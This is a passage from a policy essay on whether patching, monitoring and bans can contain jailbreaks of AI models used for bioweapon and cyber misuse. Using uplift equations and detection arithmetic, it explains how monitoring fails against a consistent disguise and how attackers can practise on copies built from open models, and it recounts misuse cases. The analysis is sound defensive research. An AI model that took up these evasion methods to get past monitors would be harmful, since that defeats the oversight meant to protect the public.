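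The red team should be at least as capable as the novices it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues would let it buy jailbreaks on black markets, search for months, and continue after the model's release. They would rather the developer overestimate the risk than underestimate it, so they let red-teamers start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker often couldn't do.

The uplift model then uses four equations:

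$$U=R_{\text{post}}-R_{\text{none}}$$

$$R_{\text{none}}=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

$$R_{\text{post}}=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The symbols come from the earlier risk formula: *a* is attempts, *D* is damage, *f_T* is how long people keep trying, and *Q* is requests per day. The chance of success *p* now has separate versions for no model (none), the unguarded model (pre) and the guarded model (post). In the last equation, the guarded model's users lag by *E(r)*.

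In the published paper, the second equation has *p*<sub>pre</sub> in place of *p*<sub>none</sub>. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Clymer and colleagues define *p*<sub>none</sub> just above it. As printed, the equation would subtract the unguarded model's risk from the guarded model's, so safeguards that delayed people would make the uplift zero or negative.

To illustrate the equations, suppose there are ten attempts a year and nobody can succeed without a model. Each attempt requires 300 answers, obtained at 10 a day, and then has a 20% chance of success. Half of the people making attempts are willing to spend at least 30 days, and one in ten at least 120 days.

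With the unguarded model, five people a year get all 300 answers, and on average one succeeds. If safeguards add 90 days, only one person a year continues long enough to get them all, and the expected number of successes falls to 0.2. If somebody then releases an easy universal jailbreak that lasts, *E(r)* drops to almost nothing and the expected number returns to one. Patching matters in this calculation because it can keep *E(r)* high.

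Clymer and colleagues know that several of their assumptions are false, and argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption that is particularly important for patching, based on the judgment of the developer's experts, is that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. The developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, so a jailbreak that lasts a day gives a novice at most three useful answers.

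The safety case builds this limit into its tests by having the developer patch after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. With only a daily patch, a red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered in one sitting. The three-request rule is reasonable if each answer leads to a day's work. But someone who can write his questions in advance might get dozens of useful answers before a real daily patch, while in the test the patch would have come after three.

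### Three months to respond

A developer also needs to know how much time it has to respond if its safeguards suddenly fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with invented but plausible-looking numbers. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears that makes the guarded model behave like the unguarded one.

The annual rate of risk starts to rise, and three months later it exceeds the level the developer considers acceptable. The developer has committed to correcting dangerous deployments within one month, by improving the safeguards or, if it can't, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues conclude that this is fast enough, although they call the one-month figure arbitrary.

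The developer has three months because the simulated projects are slow. Somebody who starts when the jailbreak appears still needs time to ask questions and act on the answers. On these figures, a developer that takes one month to respond has about two months to notice the problem. If detection took ten weeks, the response would finish too late even if the developer took only the promised month.

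The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt an attack. If a jailbreak became famous, more people might try, which would shorten the three months.

In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, a person keeps the progress he made before the safeguards changed. The rate at which his chance of success grows depends only on his current chance and the assistant available to him. Suppose 90 days with the guarded model give him the same chance as 30 days with the unguarded one. If a jailbreak appears on day 90, he continues as though he had already worked for 30 days with the unguarded model.

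They simulate the appearance of a jailbreak but not its removal. If we apply the same rule when a patch arrives, his progress slows but doesn't reset, as premises 4 and 5 predict. Risk would not return to its old level on the day of the patch, because everybody who used the jailbreak would be closer to success than before. The extra risk would last until those people had succeeded or given up.

The published pseudocode for the simulation seems to count this earlier progress twice. It calculates a person's total chance of success after the jailbreak, which already includes his earlier progress, and then adds his earlier chance again. Someone with a 10% chance just before the jailbreak would jump to 20% as soon as it appeared, without asking the model anything. If Clymer and colleagues drew their graph with the same code, the correct figure for their chosen numbers would be somewhat longer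 than three months.

None of this covers fast harms, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open question. Their safety case assumes that a novice can't succeed in less than two weeks, and they acknowledge that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. A result that the risk stays acceptable for three months therefore applies only to slow harms, which Peng and colleagues also expected rapid response to work against.

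### How exposure windows add up

Suppose a person gets 10 answers a day while a jailbreak works, and the developer patches it one day after he first uses it. If he needs five answers, he has them within half a day, so patching after a day does no more to stop him than patching after a month would. If he needs 100, the patch stops him after 10.

He keeps those 10 answers, however, and may later find another jailbreak. Ten exposure windows of one day each will give him all 100. If *q* is the number of answers he gets per day and the windows last *w₁*, *w₂* and so on, he has enough when

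$$q\,(w_1+w_2+\cdots+w_m)\ge K$$

where *K* is the number of answers he needs. The developer can keep the left-hand side low by patching faster or by having fewer jailbreaks to patch.

A developer that patches quickly can still leave its model more exposed than one that patches slowly, if its model has more jailbreaks. Suppose developer A patches 30 jailbreaks a year, each in one day, and developer B patches two, each in ten days. A's model is exposed for 30 days and B's for 20. At 10 answers a day, a person who can use every jailbreak gets 300 answers from A's model and 200 from B's.

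If he needs 250 answers, he can get enough within the year only from A's model. If he needs 50, he can get them all during one of B's windows but would need five of A's, which would take about two months if the windows were evenly spaced. A developer that wants to show how well its patching works should therefore report the total days of exposure and the longest single window as well as the typical patch time.

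The sum assumes that he can use every jailbreak, which is often unrealistic. He has to find each one himself or learn about it from someone else, and the developer may ban him in between. Anthropic's testers took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak for its earlier classifiers. At that rate, finding ten jailbreaks would take him 270 hours, compared with 27 if the first had kept working. Rapid patching can therefore multiply the time a long project spends on jailbreaking by ten, but someone who needs five answers still needs only one jailbreak.

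This burden may also discourage people before they start. Somebody who expects each jailbreak to last only a day might decide not to spend weeks looking for one. The prospect of a patch would then prevent extractions that would otherwise have happened before it. Premise 5 is therefore slightly too strong, though it still holds for anyone who has already extracted what they need.

Patching is even more effective when each question depends on the result of the last experiment. In the earlier example, a person with fifty such questions and one experiment a day needed a jailbreak that lasted fifty days. With one-day windows, he can ask roughly one question per window, so he needs about fifty windows, which would take 20 months at A's rate of 30 a year. Between windows he could repeat experiments or look for help elsewhere, but he would struggle to make progress whenever he got stuck.

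One company's patch may not end a person's access to a jailbreak, because the same jailbreak can work on models from several companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality agreements in bounty programmes leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn the other companies. If one company patches its model in a day but another equally capable model remains vulnerable for a month, a person who needs 100 answers and gets ten a day can get the remaining 90 from the second model in nine days.

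## Stopping the person rather than the jailbreak

Someone who has extracted hazardous information from a model hasn't yet harmed anyone. He may still need more answers, months of work, and materials that are hard to buy. A defender of rapid response can therefore accept that the information can't be taken back and still argue that there is time to find and stop the person who has it. For this to work, the developer has to notice him before he finishes, and somebody has to do more than close his account.

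### Monitoring every query

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris worked out this reply in detail in Redwood Research's proposal. They assumed models no harder to jailbreak than the then-current GPT-4 and Claude 2. The developer would remove most biology from its general model's training data and offer a second model for biology questions. Customers would have to prove their identity to use the second model, for instance with a passport. This would make it hard for one person to hold several accounts, and would let prosecutors find that person.

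A group of AI monitors would check questions and answers for signs of bioterrorism. They would be trained differently, and some would see only the question or only the answer, so a trick that got past one might not get past the others. Human experts would then read whatever the monitors rated most suspicious. If the experts found evidence of bioterrorism, the developer would permanently ban the customer and refer them to the FBI. The developer would also ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the model.

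The monitors don't have to be very good, because the developer needs to catch a person only once. At Redwood's 5% chance of detection per query, and if the chances are independent, the chance of catching someone before he gets the *K* answers he needs is

$$1-0.95^K$$

This table's last column shows how well Redwood's rule about more than three open FBI investigations works if attackers come one after another and every detection leads to an investigation that stays open.

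| Answers needed (*K*) | Chance of catching one person | Expected escapes if 200 try | Chance that someone escapes before the developer catches four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.2 | 2% |
| 30 | 79% | 43 | 62% |
| 10 | 40% | 120 | 97% |
| 1 | 5% | 190 | almost 100% |

The rule works well at 100 queries each, cutting the chance of at least one escape from about 70% to 2%, but it is nearly useless at ten. About six people in ten then finish before anybody notices, so the developer will almost certainly miss someone while it waits for a fourth case. If one answer is enough, even the 5% whom the monitors catch may already have the answer they wanted.

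The calculation also depends on how well the human experts recognise harmful queries. Suppose that customers send 10 million harmless queries in the time one attacker sends his 100, and that the monitors wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, the rate in Redwood's example. The experts then have to read about 10,000 harmless queries and five of his. If they recognise only half of the harmful queries they see, the chance of detection is 2.5% per query. The chance of catching him within 100 queries falls to 92%, and the expected number of escapes among 200 people rises from 1.2 to 16.

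Experts also need time to read flagged queries, so a person who has written his questions in advance could ask all 100 before an expert looks at the first flag. Redwood suggests pausing the accounts of customers who have many queries waiting for review. This would help limit how much such a person could ask, but it would also delay some legitimate researchers.

### A disguise that works every time

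All these figures assume that each query carries an independent chance of detection. In practice, wording that gets past the monitors once will probably get past them again. Suppose that half of 200 attackers use wording the monitors never detect, while the other half face a 10% chance of detection on each query. The average chance per query is still 5%. But after 100 queries each, the developer catches almost everyone in the second half and nobody in the first, so about 100 attackers escape instead of 1.2.

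Redwood Research acknowledges that the plan would fail if someone could jailbreak the model while consistently bypassing the monitors. The plan may still work because an attacker has little chance to practise evading them. Someone developing an ordinary jailbreak can see each refusal and change the wording, but a silent monitor gives no feedback until the developer bans the user.

Blocking suspicious answers weakens this advantage. Redwood discusses refusing moderately suspicious queries or passing them to a weaker model, and notes that people could then learn something about the defences from what gets through. The classifiers that developers now use to block answers have this drawback, although a silent monitor could run alongside them. An attacker can also build a copy of the system from open models and practise on it.

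Redwood's proposed test of the plan would reveal some disguises of this kind. Several red teams, each with experts in biology and in language models, would try to get about 50 varied bioterrorism queries past the monitors. If the monitors had an independent 5% chance of catching each query, they would catch 92% of such teams at least once. A team with a reliable disguise would get all 50 queries through. But the developer would learn only about disguises that its own red teams could find.

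Greenblatt first made the proposal in reply to a post by Aidan O'Gara, who wanted more research on making AI systems robust to attack. O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still relied on automated monitors, which attackers can also fool. He estimated that having people read everything instead would cost $6.25 to $18.75, depending on wages, for someone who sends ChatGPT 300 queries a month, compared with $20 in subscription revenue. Automated monitors could cut that cost by 99% if they could reliably discard 99% of queries as safe. But he wrote that attacks on detection systems often succeed in 50% or even 100% of attempts.

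Greenblatt answered that the monitors only had to rank 5% of the harmful queries among the most suspicious 0.1%. He also suspected that the high success rates came from attackers who could keep trying against the same detector. O'Gara agreed that this was true of the paper he had cited, but said others had done about as well against models such as Claude, which combined several defences. As far as he knew, Anthropic did not then ban people who attempted misuse, so nobody had tested that part of the plan, but he expected bans to help a lot.

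By the end, O'Gara thought monitors were probably already good enough, but he worried that attackers might one day get past them more than 95% of the time, perhaps with images. Greenblatt replied that some monitors could check only the model's answers, not the images.

A 95% success rate against the monitors means a 5% chance of detection, which is all Greenblatt had asked for, so the two nearly agreed on the number. Whether the 5% applies again to every query matters more, and neither had evidence on that. O'Gara noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system.

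### Searching stored conversations

A disguise that works every time may leave similar traces in every conversation, so a developer that discovers it later could use them to find everyone who used it. Redwood Research proposes that when somebody reports a jailbreak, the developer should check recent queries that look similar. A developer that has trained a new classifier as a patch could run it over stored conversations. This would produce a list of the accounts that received answers, though it wouldn't take the answers back.

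These searches can also use methods that are too slow or expensive for live traffic, and they can consider a whole conversation at once. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed threat intelligence, meaning investigations of the people who misuse its models, among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. But no search will find a jailbreak unlike any the developer knows about. A determined actor who invents his own and tells nobody may stay hidden until someone else finds the same weakness.

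The developer must still have the conversations when that happens. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable 5 data, a search six weeks after a jailbreak's first use would miss someone who got everything he needed in the first week. He may be the most urgent person to find, because he has had the most time to work. If the information takes a year to use, year-old records would still be worth searching.

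Longer retention would mean keeping many more private conversations, almost all innocent. It would also create a store of hazardous answers that somebody might steal. Redwood recognises that privacy could prevent monitoring of general-purpose models, and suggests that developers tell people not to expect privacy when they use powerful ones.

Records can be useful even after an attack, for example in finding accomplices, but by then the search has failed in its main purpose of stopping the attacker. Investigators discovered the attacker's use of ChatGPT only after the January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

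### What a ban achieves

Like patching a jailbreak, banning a person blocks later answers but leaves him with the ones he already has. If he has twenty answers and needed only those, the ban does nothing. If he needed a hundred, it may protect the public as well as an arrest would, at least until he finds another model.

Account bans are now routine. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to cyberattacks. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the five involving biology.

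The people in the biological cases were working scientists. Their projects included work on the adaptation of bird flu to mammals, the virus family that includes smallpox, and toxin design. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes two of the cases in some detail, and both are informative about monitoring and bans.

In one case, someone asked Claude to prepare a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request in May 2026. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request came through another company's AI platform, which hid that its users were in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude. When Claude rejected a prompt,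 the platform automatically sent it to models with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the requests. The operator later regained access with new identities. This is a serious problem for Redwood's calculation, which assumes that a person the developer has caught cannot start again. At a 5% chance of detection per query, someone who needs 100 answers will lose about five accounts on average. If each new account takes an afternoon to set up, monitoring will delay that person by less than a week.

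Redwood wants passports because a strict identity check would make new accounts harder to get. But a check on the account holder fails if somebody else is using the account. In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use the model, and attacked other organisations with it for about three weeks. Any identity check would have led to the victim. A genuine identity also doesn't reveal a person's purpose, as the grant application showed.

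In the second case that Singh describes, a scientist outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on bird flu. If every message had carried an independent 5% chance of detection, Anthropic would almost certainly have noticed him within the first hundred. It may have done so and then taken time to investigate, or most of the messages may have given the monitors little to detect, since he used Claude for ordinary scientific tasks such as analysing data and writing. The safeguards did keep him from Anthropic's more capable models, so he did the work with weaker ones.

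According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic said of these users that it could not "assert that they intended harm", because the same research can lead to a vaccine. These cases are good evidence that a developer can find worrying work among its users' conversations. But nobody knows whether anyone was planning an attack, so the cases are poor evidence that bans prevented one.

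Some people would therefore restrict access beforehand instead of looking for misuse afterwards. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wants only trusted researchers to have AI tools this capable in biology. His proposal is close to Redwood's separate biology service. Restricting access would reduce the number of people who could try a jailbreak, but it would do less to stop a state laboratory whose scientists look trustworthy.

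### Reports to the police

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had caught people who already had dangerous answers. Beginning in the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, most of them about poisons. Business Today reported that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests, but that some people received instructions that someone with high-school biology could follow. According to Pearl's account of the Journal's report (*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026), specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

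OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, so nobody outside the company could check whether any of them had bought ingredients or threatened someone. The users received the answers before they were banned and could have kept copies.

OpenAI's policy is to contact law enforcement about credible real-world dangers, Pearl reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* describes the standard as an imminent and credible risk of harm. The word "imminent" matters because someone who saves an answer and plans to spend a year in a laboratory poses no imminent risk, even though police would still have time to stop him. US law does not generally require AI companies to report such requests.

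OpenAI had reasons for caution. The experts judged whether the answers were accurate, not what the people asking intended. Some of those people may have been students, novelists or just curious, and hundreds of reports could waste police time and put innocent people under investigation. Even Anthropic's investigators, who in some cases had weeks of conversations to read, could not establish what their users intended.

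But a developer is also badly placed to judge intentions from a conversation alone. Police may know that a person has made threats or tried to buy a controlled chemical, while the developer knows what that person asked. In a statement quoted by KEYT, Anthropic said that AI providers will increasingly see threats in real-world use that governments can't. If neither the police nor the developer shares what it knows, the person may look harmless to both. A sensible policy might therefore be for developers to report a small number of people whose questions were both specific and dangerous, without waiting for proof that an attack is close.

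Singh reports that Anthropic shared findings from its biological cases with government authorities and other AI companies where it thought this was appropriate. The company has withheld the names of the countries and institutions involved, so outsiders can't tell whether any authority took action.

The ChatGPT case also shows a gap in Redwood's rule. The rule counts only FBI investigations, so the count will be zero if the developer never contacts the FBI, however well its monitoring works. A count of users who received a seriously dangerous answer would be a better trigger, because it doesn't depend on what the police do.

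### Barriers outside the model

Someone who has gone unnoticed may still fail at a step that doesn't involve AI. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Unlike a patch, these checks can stop someone who already has all the answers he needs. They can also expose him if the company reports a suspicious order.

Screening has known gaps. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says that researchers writing in *Science* found AI tools could produce thousands of altered genetic sequences for dangerous agents that some screening systems failed to detect. The researchers also proposed fixes. A late fix is more useful here than it is for a jailbreak, because it still works against everyone who has obtained a recipe but has not yet placed an order.

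Companies that don't screen orders are a harder problem. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes an earlier experiment in which chatbots named DNA companies thought unlikely to screen. As with jailbreaks, the average is misleading, because a buyer who can choose his supplier needs only one such company. If 95% of companies screened their orders, a buyer who knew the other 5% could still avoid screening.

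In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into the White House to brief officials. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity* (2026), the tubes held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration is a reason not to rely too heavily on access to materials as a barrier. It is weaker evidence of what beginners could do, because Casagrande was an expert and the ingredients were still unassembled.

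Assembly is slow, as the eight-week trial with beginners showed, and it isn't the last step. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert quoted by Ynetnews, thinks a major problem for experienced people is turning a virus into a weapon, rather than making it. Somebody with a complete set of answers about a pathogen may still have months of work ahead. During that time, a supplier might refuse him, a colleague might report him, or a search of old conversations might identify him.

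The police have less time to stop someone from making a poison, because extracting a toxin from a plant requires no DNA order and may take few answers and little equipment. They can still succeed. Ynetnews reports that police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician over an alleged plot involving ricin, a poison from castor beans. Poisons also usually harm far fewer people than a contagious virus could. But most of the dangerous questions in the ChatGPT case were about poisons, so banning a user without reporting them may leave the largest gap here.

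A cyberattack may take only hours. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. In another, attackers took about three hours to turn a single stolen credential into full control of a company's cloud systems. Neither attack required buying materials or doing laboratory work, so outsiders had little to notice before the damage began.

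The main barrier is repairing the flaw before an attacker uses it. Anthropic found criminals racing to exploit flaws that software makers had just fixed, before users installed the fix. A fix can therefore briefly help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. A second barrier, security programs that recognise known malware, is getting weaker. A group whose methods resembled those of Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether such programs had detected its tools, and to rebuild the tools until they went undetected. Some of its malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates.

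When a developer finds in its logs that someone has extracted a software flaw, warning the program's maker is therefore more urgent than identifying that person. But with a pathogen, the person may have months of work left, so finding them is worth a long search.

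## What a developer can claim when releasing a model

No developer can honestly promise that nobody will jailbreak its model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it acknowledged that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It therefore had to justify the release with a weaker claim about how often people will jailbreak the model and how much harm will result. The same is true of every company that releases a model it believes would be dangerous without safeguards.

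### What companies require of their safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its competitors do. It won't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, because it thinks the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others went ahead.

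One threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic plans to keep its safeguards for these models at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025, with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This plan sets a minimum strength for the safeguards but doesn't limit the risk. Under the industry recommendation, which does address risk, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require safeguards that are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

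The words "reliably, sustainably" suit a project that needs hundreds of answers, but someone who needs only three can get them without a reliable or lasting jailbreak. Anthropic's explanation of a 2025 revision helps to account for the wording. The company was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft of the model. One person privately extracting information is a different threat, but it would still count under the broader recommendation about catastrophe, so a developer should hold itself to that recommendation.

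Anthropic's earlier policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was stricter in one respect. It required the company to evaluate whether its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse before releasing a model above the threshold. One criterion, "rapid remediation", was that Anthropic would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep them from meaningfully helping anyone cause a catastrophe. This was a good test because the time allowed for a fix depended on the harm, from weeks for a slow project to none if one answer was enough to enable it.

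Version 3.4 has no requirement by that name. The nearest equivalent is a phrase about "quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations". It appears only in the industry recommendations, as an alternative or addition to restricting what the model will do. Anthropic still patches jailbreaks, as it did with Fable 5, but outsiders no longer have a published criterion for judging whether a patch came too late.

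Anthropic's policy page (2026) also includes a non-binding rapid-response plan from October 2024. Under the plan, the company would start work on a patch when it detected a jailbreak. If the patch could not be ready immediately, Anthropic would change the model's instructions to reinforce the safety limits and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. Changing the instructions could shorten the exposure window considerably, although the plan sets no deadlines.

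Anthropic's current policy improves on the old one in how it handles other companies' models. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards. It has promised to acknowledge significant risks even when its own models add little to what competitors' models already make possible. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the report. This makes it harder for two developers to each use the other's model as an excuse.

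OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it requires such safeguards during development as well as before release.

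AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. It nevertheless expresses relatively little concern about biological and cyber misuse of models that a company runs on its own computers, since the company can withdraw them and will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse. Expecting such early warning is reasonable for many cybercrimes, where early victims give some warning, but not for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

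OpenAI is rewriting the framework again. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards.

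The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached a misuse threshold only after a governance body inside the company finds the model's safety case adequate. The company can revise the safety case after release as testers find new weaknesses. This policy is closer to the approach of Clymer and colleagues than the other two are, but the company still judges its own case. None of the three companies has set a numerical limit on the risk it will accept.

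### FAR.AI's minimal standard

Outsiders can check a model against a lower bar, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with its test results. It requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date defences against a specified set of popular jailbreak techniques and their combinations. No known or easily found combination should reliably get the model to help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose a standard that developers can meet with publicly described defences that several companies already use. They recommend independent filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring of its reasoning and internal activity, so that the model is still protected if one filter fails.

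Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the July 2026 tests, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no failures. Timm and colleagues conclude little from a pass because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. But they say that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, and that better engineering could have prevented the failure.

The standard also counts only reliable jailbreaks. A jailbreak that worked once, on a single deadly question, would not count against a model, so a pass is weak evidence about harms that take only one answer. The standard may be most useful for ruling out some claims. For example, a promise to patch each universal jailbreak within a day of its discovery offers little protection if an attacker can find one for a few hundred dollars and the model has dozens more.

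### Putting a number on the risk

A developer could instead estimate how many attacks its model will cause:

$$\text{expected attacks a year due to the model}=N\times q\times u$$

*N* is the number of determined actors who try to use the model in a year. *q* is the chance that each one extracts enough information before the developer stops him, and *u* is the uplift, or how much that information raises his chance of carrying out an attack. Suppose *N* is 50, *q* is 0.6%, and *u* is 2 percentage points. The model then causes an average of 50 × 0.006 × 0.02 = 0.006 attacks a year, or about one every 167 years.

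The argument from a single success does not refute this claim, because a developer making it accepts all five of the argument's premises. The developer counts anyone who obtains the information before a patch as having fully succeeded, however quickly the patch follows. Patching, monitoring and bans get credit only for stopping people who do not yet have all of the information.

The estimate also has to cover one kind of harm at a time. If each attack is a pandemic that kills a million people, 0.006 attacks a year means 6,000 expected deaths a year. If each attack is a poisoning that kills two people, the same rate means about one expected death every 83 years. A developer might reasonably release the model in the second case but not in the first.

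All three inputs are poorly known. Nobody has a count of determined actors, and the hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons may have included very few. The best evidence on uplift is a trial in which beginners used models from mid-2025, and its results were compatible with anything from the models slightly hindering them to helping them a lot. Of the three, the developer can learn the most about *q*, by paying skilled red-teamers to attempt whole projects while its monitoring runs. It still has to guess how they compare with real attackers.

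Suppose that each input could be ten times too high or too low. If all three are too low, the true figure is six attacks a year, and if all three are too high, it is one in 167,000 years. Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will cancel. If we treat each tenfold range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, the combined error is a factor of

$$10^{\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2}}\approx 54$$

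in either direction. The 90% range is then from about one attack in 9,000 years to one every three years. A developer that published only its best guess of 0.006 would be hiding most of what matters. It should publish the upper end too, and be able to defend releasing the model even if that figure is right.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. In the example, the 0.6% could come from one expert with a 30% chance and 49 people with no chance at all. If the expert's uplift is 10 percentage points and everyone else's is about 1.8, the average is still 2, but the expected number of attacks is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 a year, five times the original estimate. If the expert could have managed without the model, the figure would instead be close to zero. So a developer should make separate estimates for beginners, trained individuals and well-funded groups, include anyone who receives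 extracted information from someone else, and add up the results.

The statements that developers more often make can serve as evidence for parts of this estimate, but none can replace it.

| Statement | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| We patch reported jailbreaks within a day | Long projects get fewer answers from each jailbreak | Use before the report, and harms that take few answers |
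| We block 99% of attempts with a known technique | Most people who learn the technique later will fail | Other techniques, and answers already given |
| Testers found no universal jailbreak | Long projects probably require a lot of expert time | Narrow jailbreaks, and attackers better than the testers |
| Other models can already do this | This model adds little on its own | The total risk if every developer reasons the same way |

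### Why irreversibility favours testing first

A developer with such an uncertain estimate may have reason to wait rather than release the model and see what happens. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar decision: whether to develop a natural area when nobody could undo the development and people might later learn more about its costs and benefits. They showed that waiting has extra value in such cases because it leaves the choice open. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome and not about risk.

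To apply this to a model, suppose that its release earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the safeguards are weak, in which case the developer discovers this during the first period and withdraws the model. By then people have extracted information that does damage worth *C*. Releasing now is worth

$$0.9\times 20+0.1\times(10-C)$$

If the developer waits, it earns nothing in the first period but uses the time to test the safeguards. It then releases the model only if they are strong, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

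| Damage if the safeguards are weak | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1 | 9 |
| 20 | 17 | 9 |
| 0 | 19 | 9 |

The last row shows the decision if withdrawing the model also took back the information, in which case releasing early would be an easy choice. With damage of 200, early release is worse than never releasing. Releasing early and waiting are equally good when the damage is 100, because the expected damage (10% of 100) equals the 10 that the developer gives up by waiting. A developer can therefore have reason to wait even if weak safeguards are unlikely. At damage of 200, a chance of just over 5% is enough.

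This assumes a perfect test, which no developer has. If testing catches only half of weak safeguards, waiting is worth 9 − 0.05 × 190, or −0.5, hardly better than releasing now. Testing has to catch about 53% of weak safeguards before a delayed release is better than not releasing the model. Delay without good testing has little value, and some weaknesses may be found only when millions of people use the model.

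A limited release can help. Suppose the developer gives the model only to vetted organisations in the first period, earns 3 from them, and learns as much about the safeguards as it would from the perfect test. The limited release is then worth 3 + 9 = 12, compared with 9 for testing alone. But vetted users who don't want to misuse a model may never discover how to do it, so the developer would also have to pay some of them to try.

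The calculation includes everyone's gains and losses, but the developer may keep the earnings while other people bear the damage. If the developer bears none of the damage, releasing now is worth 19 to it in every row. A developer that expects a rival to release a similar model next month also has less reason to wait, since the rival's customers may extract the same information anyway. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for not binding itself to the industry recommendations. Both problems are reasons for outside rules that apply to every developer.

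### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to deal with a jailbreak when it was too late to delay the model's release. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems, while Fable 5 went to the public. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on its safeguards. It also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

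When Anthropic stated on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work, the UK's AI Security Institute already had its own jailbreak, which it had extended to long autonomous tasks. Both can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on a limited range of requests, but CNAS does not report how broad it was.

The government acted on a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law, which the government had never before used to restrict an AI model. The order covered both models and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

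The administration's public account was brief. It attributed the report of the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner".

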